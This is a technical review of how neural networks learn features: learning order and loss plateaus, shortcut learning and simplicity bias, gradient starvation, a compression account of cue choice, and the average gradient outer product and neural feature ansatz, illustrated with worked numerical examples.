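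Training then alternates between two phases. In the first, each dormant neuron turns towards a direction of high utility while its weights grow slowly. The loss hardly changes, so its graph shows a plateau. In the second, one neuron becomes large enough to affect the loss, and the active neurons adjust together until they cannot reduce the loss any further. The loss drops sharply and r(x) changes, and the remaining dormant neurons repeat the first phase with the new r(x).

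For common types of neuron, the weights grow exponentially, and the time they take to grow from a starting length α to 1 is

t = ln(1/α) / (2ηU)

as long as U holds steady. With α = 0.001 and η = 0.1, a neuron with a utility of 0.5 becomes active at about t = 69, and one with a utility of 0.05 at about t = 691. The spectral account would have both errors shrinking from the first step, only at different speeds. Here the weaker pattern has almost no effect for a long time and then appears suddenly.

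Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) had already linked such steps to the structure of the task in *SGD learning on neural networks*. They define a target's "leap" as roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must combine at once to make progress. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those before it, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that training time grows as d², or as d to the power of the leap if that is greater, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that is around 10,000 steps for the first target and a million for the second. They prove a version of this for some two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs.

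Kunin and colleagues proved that, for one very simple kind of linear network, their two-phase description becomes exact as the starting weights approach zero. It also closely matched simulated training in three other settings, including addition on a 20-hour clock, where the network received each number as a shifted copy of one template made of three waves. The network learned the strongest waves first. In the run they show, the strongest wave also had the lowest frequency, so that run alone doesn't establish which property set the order, but their derivation ranks the waves by strength alone. This need not conflict with the earlier sine-wave experiments, because Rahaman's network received only a position between 0 and 1, whereas in the clock task a strong wave is strong in both the input and the target.

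None of these tests used photographs or ordinary text, and the theory covers only two-layer networks. Loss curves in practice are also often smooth. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Layer by layer

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, offer an account for deeper networks. Write z for the activations that reach a layer and y for the label, with labels averaging zero. The layer first looks for the direction in z that correlates best with y. It then looks for directions whose squares correlate with y, using a table C in which the entry for row i and column j is

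Cᵢⱼ = average of y·zᵢ·zⱼ

These directions are the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The procedure keeps the best few, passes them through a random non-linear layer, and repeats the search on the result.

An example with two values shows what the second search adds. Let z₁ and z₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be their product. Neither value alone correlates with the label, so the first search finds nothing. In C, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are 1, so one leading direction is z₁ + z₂. Its square is 4 when the label is +1 and 0 when the label is −1, so the square determines the label.

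By this account, a network can learn a pattern only once the pattern's correlation with the label is larger than the chance correlations in a limited dataset. Chance correlations shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so a pattern half as strong needs about four times as much data, other things being equal. Depth helps when a complicated target can be built from simple steps. In one artificial task with d inputs, a fixed kernel needs at least on the order of d⁴ examples to beat guessing, while a layered procedure needs somewhat more than d^2.5. For 100 inputs, those figures are 100 million and 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

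The derivation assumes that layers train one after another, that each layer starts with much smaller weights than the one before it, and that training has not gone on for long. Dandi and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary gradient descent on the task of sorting CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles. The procedure matched or beat gradient descent when there were few examples or few training steps, but gradient descent did better with more of both. When applied directly to pixels, the procedure found colour and edge filters much like those in the first layer of ordinary image networks.

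They also checked whether gradient descent finds the same features. When they trained a network one layer at a time, the main directions in each layer moved towards the procedure's directions while that layer was training. When they trained all the layers together, as people normally do, these stages disappeared. The procedure also predicted quite well how many images are needed to extract each feature, but that test used features the procedure itself had extracted from samples of different sizes, so it doesn't show that gradient descent needs the same number.

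### Simple statistics before complex ones

Another approach is to find which facts about the data a network's answers depend on, without examining its inner workings. The simplest are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel in pictures of ships. Covariances are more complex and describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics are more complex still and involve three or more pixels at once. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjecture that classifiers learn to use them in that order in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*.

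For a single neuron, the order can be derived mathematically. At first, the neuron's weights point along the difference between the two class means. Later they also reflect the covariances within each class, and then higher-order statistics. The neuron uses this added information to place the boundary between the classes, which stays a straight line throughout, so the function it learns doesn't become more complicated.

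Training on the earlier bell-curve example, in which x₂ is as predictive as x₁ but has a tenth of its scale, goes through the first two stages. A linear classifier that starts from zero first moves its weights towards (2, 0.2). There it is 97.8% accurate, and flipping its answer on a typical input takes a change of about 2.0. Its weights then turn slowly towards the best rule, (2, 20), which is slightly more accurate, but a change of only 0.40 flips its answer. With squared error and η = 0.1, the error in the first component falls to 1% of its initial value in fewer than ten steps, while the error in the second takes about 2,600. The classifier learns the fragile cue last because the cue's scale is small, but fragile cues in real images may not all have small scales.

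To test deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues built imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest kept only each class's means and covariances, and two better ones used image generators. The researchers trained a standard 18-layer network on each imitation and tested it on real images. For about the first 50 steps, training on the crudest imitation gave the same accuracy as training on real images. With the two better imitations, accuracy stayed the same for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Other types of network gave similar results, as did one already trained on ImageNet, so small random starting weights are not the whole explanation. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks use the same information, and all the images came from CIFAR-10 or imitations of it.

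Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, ran a more direct test by training on real images and changing the test images instead. They adjusted pictures of one class to match the means and covariances of a second class. If the adjustment had no effect, a good classifier would choose the second class much less than 10% of the time. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network chose it more than 40% of the time.

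Another experiment used images that were random except that their means and covariances matched those of a class. To a person, the CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs. Early in training, networks still classified these images largely by those statistics. On some datasets, a few networks were more accurate on images that matched a class only in the distribution of each separate pixel than on real images. Later in training, accuracy on the generated images fell, often below chance. A pattern learned early therefore may not dominate the finished network.

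The same order appears in language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the simplest statistics are how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. Belrose and colleagues tested models with 14 million to 12 billion weights on artificial text that had only the right token frequencies, or only the right frequencies of pairs. The models reached their best predictions on the first kind of text earlier in training than on the second. They then got worse on both, but the larger models later improved again by inferring the statistics from the text they were given. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which models' predictions followed the frequencies of single tokens first, then pairs, then triples, across different model sizes and designs.

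These findings resemble the plateaus and drops that Kunin and colleagues describe. In an artificial task in *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), a two-layer network learned a difference in means, then in covariances, then in higher-order statistics, and its test error plateaued for long periods in between. The theories still make separate claims because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, spectral bias concerns the function that a network learns, while the order of statistics concerns the data. They suggest that both might come from a preference for patterns that are unusually common in training data, if common patterns also happen to be smooth and statistically simple, but nobody has shown this. They also mention OpenFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. Early in training, its predictions look like flattened versions of the final shapes, as if it learned one spatial dimension after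 another, and it is unclear which theory, if any, could have predicted that.

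## When several cues predict the label, which one does the network rely on?

The patterns a network learns first may not be the ones it relies on when training ends. But when a shortcut and a better cue both predict the label, the trained network often relies on the shortcut, even if the better cue would give more correct answers. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

### Predictivity and availability

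In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the cue alone gives the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the raw input. The grass in the invented cow photographs is 90% predictive and probably highly available, because it fills so much of the picture.

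To vary the two properties separately, they built artificial datasets in which each example has a core cue and a shortcut cue. Each cue's value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean μ times the label, which is +1 or −1. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28. The network doesn't receive the two values directly. It receives 100 numbers,

x = a₁·z₁·w₁ + a₂·z₂·w₂

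where z₁ and z₂ are the values of the shortcut and the core cue, w₁ and w₂ are random directions of length 1, and a₁ and a₂ set the scale of each cue. Raising a₁ makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity. The researchers could also make a cue less available by passing it through random non-linear layers, which the network then has to undo.

Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, because it carries information. In these datasets, if a shortcut is right 85% of the time and a core cue is right 90% of the time, a classifier should use both and give the core cue about two and a half times the weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more closely a network's answers followed the shortcut than the core cue, then subtracted the same figure for the best possible classifier to get what they call the shortcut bias.

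When both cues were 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. They favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, provided its scale was large enough. Adding layers increased this bias. Linear networks showed little of the bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear neurons was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square on each image, used each shape's colour as a cue, and varied the shapes' sizes. A standard 18-layer network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less predictive cue. This may be one reason that backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the animal, so often become shortcuts.

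They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, networks misclassified many more birds whose background matched the other class. The increase was much larger than it was for the best possible classifier. Hermann and colleagues infer that the background is more available than the bird. On its own, this inference is nearly circular, because it measures availability by the behaviour that availability is supposed to explain. Their next experiment is better evidence. When they made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing patches or colour from the background, accuracy rose on images where the bird and background conflicted.

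### The simplest cue can take over completely

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found a more extreme version of the bias. It defines a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that cue allows. If every positive example has a value above 0.1 and every negative one a value below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the two classes occupy five alternating bands of values, the boundary needs four pieces. Spectral bias would also suggest that the network learns the banded cue more slowly, because the label flips back and forth as the value rises.

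Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples with one simple cue and 49 banded ones, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded cues at once left the accuracy unchanged and the logits essentially the same. The result held with 249 banded cues.

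The result was similar for images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four types of large image network classified these images perfectly without using the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple cue predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every banded cue always did. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it relied on it alone and reached only about 95%. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training removed the bias.

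This evidence comes from datasets in which researchers have already divided the input into separate cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers use such datasets because they lack a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Natural photographs rarely contain two unrelated cues that each predict the label perfectly, so networks may be less likely to ignore a useful cue completely there.

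### Why a strong cue crowds out a weak one

Scale alone can determine which of two cues a model relies on. Suppose both cues always agree with the label, but one has size 1 and the other has size 3, so the inputs are (1, 3) for class +1 and (−1, −3) for class −1. A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its margin is the score times the label, which is w₁ + 3w₂ for both classes, and a positive margin means the answer is right.

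Infinitely many pairs of weights give a margin of 1. The pair (1, 0) uses only the small cue, and (0, 1/3) uses only the large one. The pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂² is (0.1, 0.3). With these weights, the small cue contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the margin, and the large one contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The large cue contributes nine times as much because its size and its weight are both three times as large. If the two cues disagree in a new example, the large one far outweighs the small one and determines the prediction.

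Gradient descent reaches this split even when the training objective doesn't penalize large weights. Shah and colleagues recount earlier work proving that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, training moves its weights towards the direction with the largest margin for their length. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 point in the same direction.

A second mechanism works through the training signal. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class. With two classes and a margin of m, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to

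1 / (1 + eᵐ)

The pull is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0. Once a strong cue has raised m to 4, the pull is 0.018, about 28 times weaker, so a weak cue in the same example has almost no signal left to learn from. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, using a case where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

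In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified case with lazy training, cross-entropy loss and two slightly coupled features of unequal strength. They also showed that a small change in the data can cause it. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary between two crescent-shaped groups of points, using both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the two groups, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. The new boundary ran very close to the data, which leaves the network vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

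Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the logits. The network can no longer lower its loss by growing ever more confident in the strong cue, so the examples keep supplying a training signal. They tested it by training networks to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. The second network had still learned colour, and it did as badly as the first when shown colour alone. But it was much less confident in colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

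In that experiment a quarter of the training labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was more predictive in training, so the network's reliance on it isn't a case of availability overriding predictivity. The experiment does show that a network can learn a second cue it would otherwise neglect. However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty with access to the test conditions, which people don't usually have.

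On a task with celebrity photographs, a similar penalty raised accuracy on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images, from 40% to 83%. Accuracy over all images fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

### Why linear networks can look unbiased

The classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, which explains why they found linear networks to be nearly unbiased, while the margin example shows a bias toward large cues. When each cue is wrong 10% of the time, no set of weights classifies every example correctly, and the loss has a definite minimum. Tripling the size of a cue then changes nothing important, because a third of the weight gives the same output. In the margin example, countless combinations of the cues fit the data perfectly, and training selects the one with the shortest weight vector. This favors a large cue, because it needs only a small weight.

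Hermann and colleagues also give a proof that linear networks are unbiased, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. It applies to very wide two-layer networks and classes with very little spread, and it covers only whether rescaling a cue changes the shape of the learned function. The shape cannot change in a linear network because, in this limit, the network can learn only one function, up to a constant factor. With cues of size 1 and 3, that function still takes 90% of its output from the larger cue. For networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative totals with zero, the proof shows a bias towards whichever cue has the larger product of scale and mean. This bias first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the proof establishes its direction but reveals little about its size. The experiments are stronger evidence for both types of network.

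Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show another way for a linear network to favour a shortcut, even when nothing pushes it towards a large margin. They divide the data into groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and assume that the average inputs of the groups lie at right angles to one another. If a linear network minimises the squared error, the weight on a group's direction has the size

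πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the length of its average input, and v is the average variance within the groups. Take m = 1 and v = 0.25. A group with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 5% gets 0.17. If v is 0, both weights are 1, and the imbalance has no effect on the final network. The shortcut therefore wins through a combination of unequal groups and spread within them.

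This doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues either, because the two papers use different standards. Hermann and colleagues compare a network with the best classifier for its training data. In the case that Lim and colleagues analyse, the network is already the best linear fit to its training data by squared error, yet it still performs badly on the rare groups. Their analysis also limits how much spectral decoupling can be expected to help, because as its penalty gets very strong, the cross-entropy solution approaches the squared-error solution, which still favours the large groups.

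Lim and colleagues also propose a measure of availability for real images, based on how well a set of labels aligns with the patterns that a network's kernel learns fastest. On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. The measure partly addresses the worry about circularity because it is computed from the kernel, not from the network's answers. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting those answers, and they report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

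### Paying for a complicated rule

Scale and simplicity explain why a network might favour a shortcut, but not why the same network might give it up when it has more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of description. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels, then send whatever corrections the rule needs. A complicated rule takes more bits to send but leaves fewer corrections. In their account, a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the lowest total:

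total cost = model cost + N × excess data cost

The model cost is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The excess data cost is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible predictions. For example, if the labels can be predicted with certainty, a rule that always gives the correct label a probability of 81% uses about 0.30 extra bits per label.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.30 excess bits per example, while a robust rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.10 excess bits per example. The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe but 0.20 fewer bits per example, so its total is smaller once the number of examples, N, exceeds 900 / 0.20 = 4,500. This threshold would be lower if the shortcut were less predictive and higher if the robust rule were more complicated.

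More data can later do harm, because the robust rule may not be the most predictive one. In the pneumonia example, a network could do better on scans from familiar hospitals by learning many small signs of where each scan came from and how common the disease was there. Suppose this rule takes 5,000 bits plus 0.02 bits per example, which is 4,000 bits more than the robust rule at the start but 0.08 bits less per example. It overtakes the robust rule at 4,000 / 0.08 = 50,000 examples, and a network that has learned it then fails on scans from a new hospital.

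| Examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Place-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400 bits** | 1,100 bits | 5,020 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,100 bits | **2,000 bits** | 5,200 bits |
| 100,000 | 30,100 bits | 11,000 bits | **7,000 bits** |

To measure the model cost in a real network, Marty and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger sets of examples in which only one cue predicted the label. At each size, they recorded how much worse the network predicted the next examples than the fully trained network did, then added up the differences. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

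In a test of the account, networks had to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Each image came from one of two environments. In the first, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the second the colours were reversed. In one experiment, a quarter of the images came from one environment and the rest from the other, so colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while shape always did. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many.

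In a second experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the accuracy of shape to 85%. A strip of black and white pixels along the right edge showed which environment applied, and therefore what the colour meant, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use the strip. As the amount of data grew, the networks at first relied more on shape. With still more data, they switched to the strip and the colour, as the account predicts.

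Marty and colleagues then varied how predictive and how complicated the cues were, and compared the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which networks switched from one cue to another. The correlation was an impressive 0.976, partly because the predictions used learning curves from the same type of network. The account can therefore forecast how a network will choose between cues only after someone has measured how it learns each one separately. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the cues were neatly separated. Even in this simple setting, the networks switched gradually rather than all at once, as the account predicts they should.

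The account may also explain the network that stopped at 95% accuracy. In that dataset, the simple cue gave no information about 10% of the examples, so relying on it used about 0.1 excess bits per example. Learning a banded cue would save those 0.1 bits. Without the simple cue, the network would otherwise have to guess, so learning the banded cue would save a full bit per example. A network could therefore need about ten times as much data to learn the banded cue alongside the simple one as to learn it alone. Marty and colleagues did not test this case, and a training signal that is too weak could produce the same result.

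### Changing which cue wins

If the bias towards simple cues came only from the data and gradient descent, changing the network's design wouldn't affect it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*) changed only the activation function, the non-linear rule each neuron applies to its summed input. They replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve made of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a new network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve these networks' accuracy on separate validation images.

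Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of a digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, with ten classes. Both parts predicted the label in training, but only one did in each test. Networks with ReLU activations relied on the digit and did no better than guessing when only the photograph predicted the label. They then learned one activation function for each part, and each function made networks rely more on its part. The training images were the same in every case, so the network's design influences which cue it uses.

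The learned activation function gave only partial control over which cue the networks used. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough training the networks went back to relying on the digits. Learning the function also required validation images in which only the desired part predicted the label, so the researchers had to know in advance which cue they wanted. A bias towards simple functions is often useful. On four standard image datasets, learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU became smoother versions of it.

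Different types of network also trade off predictivity and availability differently. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers, with small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each cue was a parity, a string of d bits in which the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label, so longer strings make the cue much less available. Adding errors makes it less predictive.

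Transformers handled errors better, and perceptrons handled long strings better, especially with more data. In one test, Paren combined five weak cues, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. A majority vote of the weak cues would be right only about 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both types of network still made poor use of the perfect cue once it was 10 bits long, unless the weak cues were as short as 2 bits. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, so they had learned something that did not carry over to new examples.

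Paren also found that more data could make a Transformer worse, but for a different reason than Marty and colleagues give. With a single error-free parity of 18 bits and a fixed number of training steps, test accuracy was 76% with 8,000 examples and 50%, the rate for guessing, with 80,000. The network trained on 80,000 examples was right on only 51% of them, so it had failed to learn its training data rather than switched to a more predictive rule. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, accuracy with 80,000 examples rose to 100%.

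Design may not account for all of the difference between the Transformers and the perceptrons, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many weights as perceptrons of the same nominal width and were trained with different settings. Parity is also an unusually hard cue, because seeing only some of the bits gives no evidence of their parity, whereas seeing part of a cow's outline gives some evidence of a cow.

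## Can one formula show which input directions a trained network amplifies?

Shuffling a cue shows whether a network relies on it, but someone must first divide the input into cues, and nobody has a list of cues for an ordinary photograph. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that anyone can calculate from a trained model without such a list. It shows which directions in the input change the model's output most, on average over a dataset. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes, such as brightening one pixel while dimming another by twice as much. Statisticians used related averages as early as 1989, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026). The newer claim is that a network's weights come to match this matrix during training.

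### From one gradient to a matrix

Write the input gradient at x as a column of numbers, ∇f(x). Multiplying it by its own transpose gives a square table in which the entry for row i and column j is the rate for input i times the rate for input j. The AGOP is the average of these tables:

AGOP = average over the data of ∇f(x)·∇f(x)ᵀ

The function f = 2x₁ + x₂² ignores a third input, x₃, so its gradient is (2, 2x₂, 0). If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the diagonal entries of the AGOP are the averages of 4, 4x₂² and 0, which are 4, 4 and 0. The off-diagonal entries are averages of either 4x₂ or 0, so they are all 0. The average gradient is (2, 0, 0), which would suggest that x₂ has no effect, because the positive and negative slopes along x₂ cancel. The AGOP does register x₂, because its diagonal entries average the squares of the slopes, which are never negative and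 so cannot cancel.

For any direction z of length 1, zᵀ·AGOP·z is the average squared rate at which the output changes along z. Small changes to the input therefore affect the output most, on average, along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

That measures sensitivity, which can differ from how much an input contributes. In the earlier bell-curve example, x₁ and x₂ contribute equally to the score 2x₁ + 20x₂, but their diagonal entries in the AGOP are 4 and 400.

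### The neural feature ansatz

Let W be the weight matrix of one layer, with a row for each neuron. If the layer's input moves by z, the neurons' totals move by Wz, and the squared length of that movement is zᵀWᵀWz. The matrix WᵀW thus records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that in a trained network this matrix is proportional to the AGOP, calculated with respect to the layer's input. They called the proposal an ansatz, meaning an educated guess to be tested. Their first statement had no exponent, but the general form, associated with the version that *Science* published in 2024, allows a power:

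WᵀW ∝ AGOP^α, with α > 0

Raising such a matrix to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. Under the ansatz, a layer therefore amplifies the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

Part of the match is automatic. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the neurons' totals. The AGOP is therefore WᵀGW, where G is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to those totals. If G is proportional to the identity matrix, the ansatz holds with α = 1 even for random weights. The main theorem in the 2022 paper works much like this. It assumes normally distributed inputs and extremely wide later layers with independent random weights. Because it holds for any first layer, trained or not, it can't explain what training does. The paper's other proofs cover narrow cases, such as a single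 training example or a single step of gradient descent.

The case for the ansatz is therefore mostly experimental. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. They subtracted each layer's starting weights to isolate what training had changed. The median correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was above 0.85, and the AGOP matched the trained weights better than the starting weights did. For networks that detected attributes in photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiling.

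One of the face networks detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy. Its AGOP showed that the output was most sensitive to the pixels around the eyes. When the researchers gave everyone in the test photographs the same person's lips, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points, but when they did this with the eyes, it fell by 27.2. The network had apparently learned to use the eyes as a shortcut, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. This experiment is better evidence that the AGOP can find what a network uses than the correlations are, because the researchers changed the images and measured the effect. It does not test whether the weights match the AGOP.

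The researchers also trained a network on images of 500 aeroplanes and 53 trucks. Each image had a small star in the corner, and the star's colour indicated the class. The network fitted nearly all the training images while its test accuracy was still about 80%. With more training, the star's pixels came to dominate both WᵀW and the AGOP, and test accuracy rose to 99.4%.

### Recursive feature machines

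If the AGOP captures how networks learn features, it should be able to give features to a model that normally learns none. A kernel machine is such a model. It predicts by comparing a new input with every training example, using a measure of similarity that someone has fixed in advance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues made the measure adjustable by defining the squared distance between inputs x and z as

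(x − z)ᵀM(x − z)

Their recursive feature machine, or RFM, starts with M as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. It fits the kernel machine, calculates the AGOP of the fitted predictor, replaces M with it, and repeats. With the AGOP from the example above, M would have 4, 4 and 0 on its diagonal. Two inputs that differ only in x₃ would then be at distance zero, so the next fit would treat them as identical.

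On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without learned features and 79.4% for neural networks. On 12 face tasks, the leading direction in M had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading direction in a network's first layer. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if the target depends on only a few directions, the AGOP of an ordinary kernel fit can already recover them. The next round stretches those directions and leaves the others almost unchanged.

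RFMs show that the AGOP is enough to learn useful features without gradient descent on weights. This doesn't prove that networks learn features the same way, since another rule might work equally well.

### Which exponent, and when does the ansatz fail?

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the exponent depends on depth. If a network has L linear layers that start out balanced, which roughly means that neighbouring layers amplify by the same amounts, then gradient descent with very small steps keeps the first layer's WᵀW equal to AGOP^(1/L).

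Suppose each of three layers doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, so the network's two outputs are 8x₁ and x₂. With several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of each output's average gradient outer product, so its diagonal entries here are 64 and 1. The diagonal entries of the first layer's WᵀW are 4 and 1, the cube roots of 64 and 1. The AGOP exaggerates the differences between directions in the first layer more as the network gets deeper.

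Plain gradient descent preserves any initial imbalance between the layers. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, removes the imbalance exponentially fast. In experiments with ordinary starting weights, 1/L was the best exponent when the weight decay was strong enough.

For non-linear networks, Tansley and colleagues give a case in which no exponent works. The target is max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), and inputs are equally likely to fall in each quarter of the plane. Two ReLU neurons compute it exactly, one for each input, so WᵀW is the identity matrix and the layer amplifies all directions equally. The gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), depending on the quarter. Averaging the outer products gives an AGOP with 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalue is 3/4 for the direction in which both inputs rise together and 1/4 for the one in which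 one rises and the other falls. Raising the AGOP to a positive power cannot make these eigenvalues equal, as they are in WᵀW.

Adding a third neuron that sums x₁ and x₂ but has an output weight of zero makes WᵀW exactly proportional to the AGOP without changing the network's output. The weights contain information that the AGOP cannot, because the AGOP with respect to the input depends only on the function the network computes. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about targets that depend on a single direction. Every network that fits such a target exactly has the same AGOP, even if its hidden neurons point in different directions.

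A mismatch also appears in trained networks, not only in these hand-built cases. In experiments in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), the directions that mattered for the task held 83% to 90% of the AGOP's total but only 29% to 50% of the first layer's squared weights, which rules out simple proportionality between the two in those networks. Raising the AGOP to a power below 1 would narrow the gap, because it shrinks large eigenvalues relative to small ones, but the paper did not test this.

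### A condition that must hold when training stops

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from a fact about training instead of a guess. With weight decay of strength λ, the weights stop moving only when the pull of the data on each weight exactly cancels the shrinkage. For a layer with input h and weights W, that means

λW + average of (∂ℓ/∂(Wh))·hᵀ = 0

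where ℓ is the loss on one example. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ and rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∂ℓ/∂h)·hᵀ

We can check the formula on a model with one weight, f = wx, using a single training example x = 1, y = 1, a loss of ½(w − 1)² and λ = 0.25. Training stops when w − 1 + 0.25w = 0, so w = 0.8 and w² = 0.64. The loss changes with the input at a rate of (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.16, and dividing the size of that rate by λ also gives 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

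The formula has no exponent to choose, and it applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In five-layer networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, it generally matched the final weights more closely than the AGOP did. But it requires weight decay and holds only once training has settled. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the weights stayed low for most of training, then rose sharply. The theorem also holds at every point where the weights could stop, so it does not explain why training reaches one such point rather than another.

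Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a dataset on which the two formulas disagree. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient at that common input is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP, which averages over inputs, lies almost entirely on x₁ and x₂. But the network also learned the x₃x₄ term, which matters only on the rare inputs and requires much larger weights for x₃ and x₄. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the theorem's formula scored 0.994 against the trained weights, and the AGOP scored less than 0.068.

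Boix-Adsera and colleagues help explain why the ansatz usually works. They show that, for a common family of kernels, the AGOP and a version of their own matrix are sums of the same terms, one for each pair of training examples. The sums differ only in how they weight the pairs, and both sets of weights measure how similar the two examples are. In a test on addition modulo 61, where sums wrap around to 0 at 61, the weights were nearly proportional.

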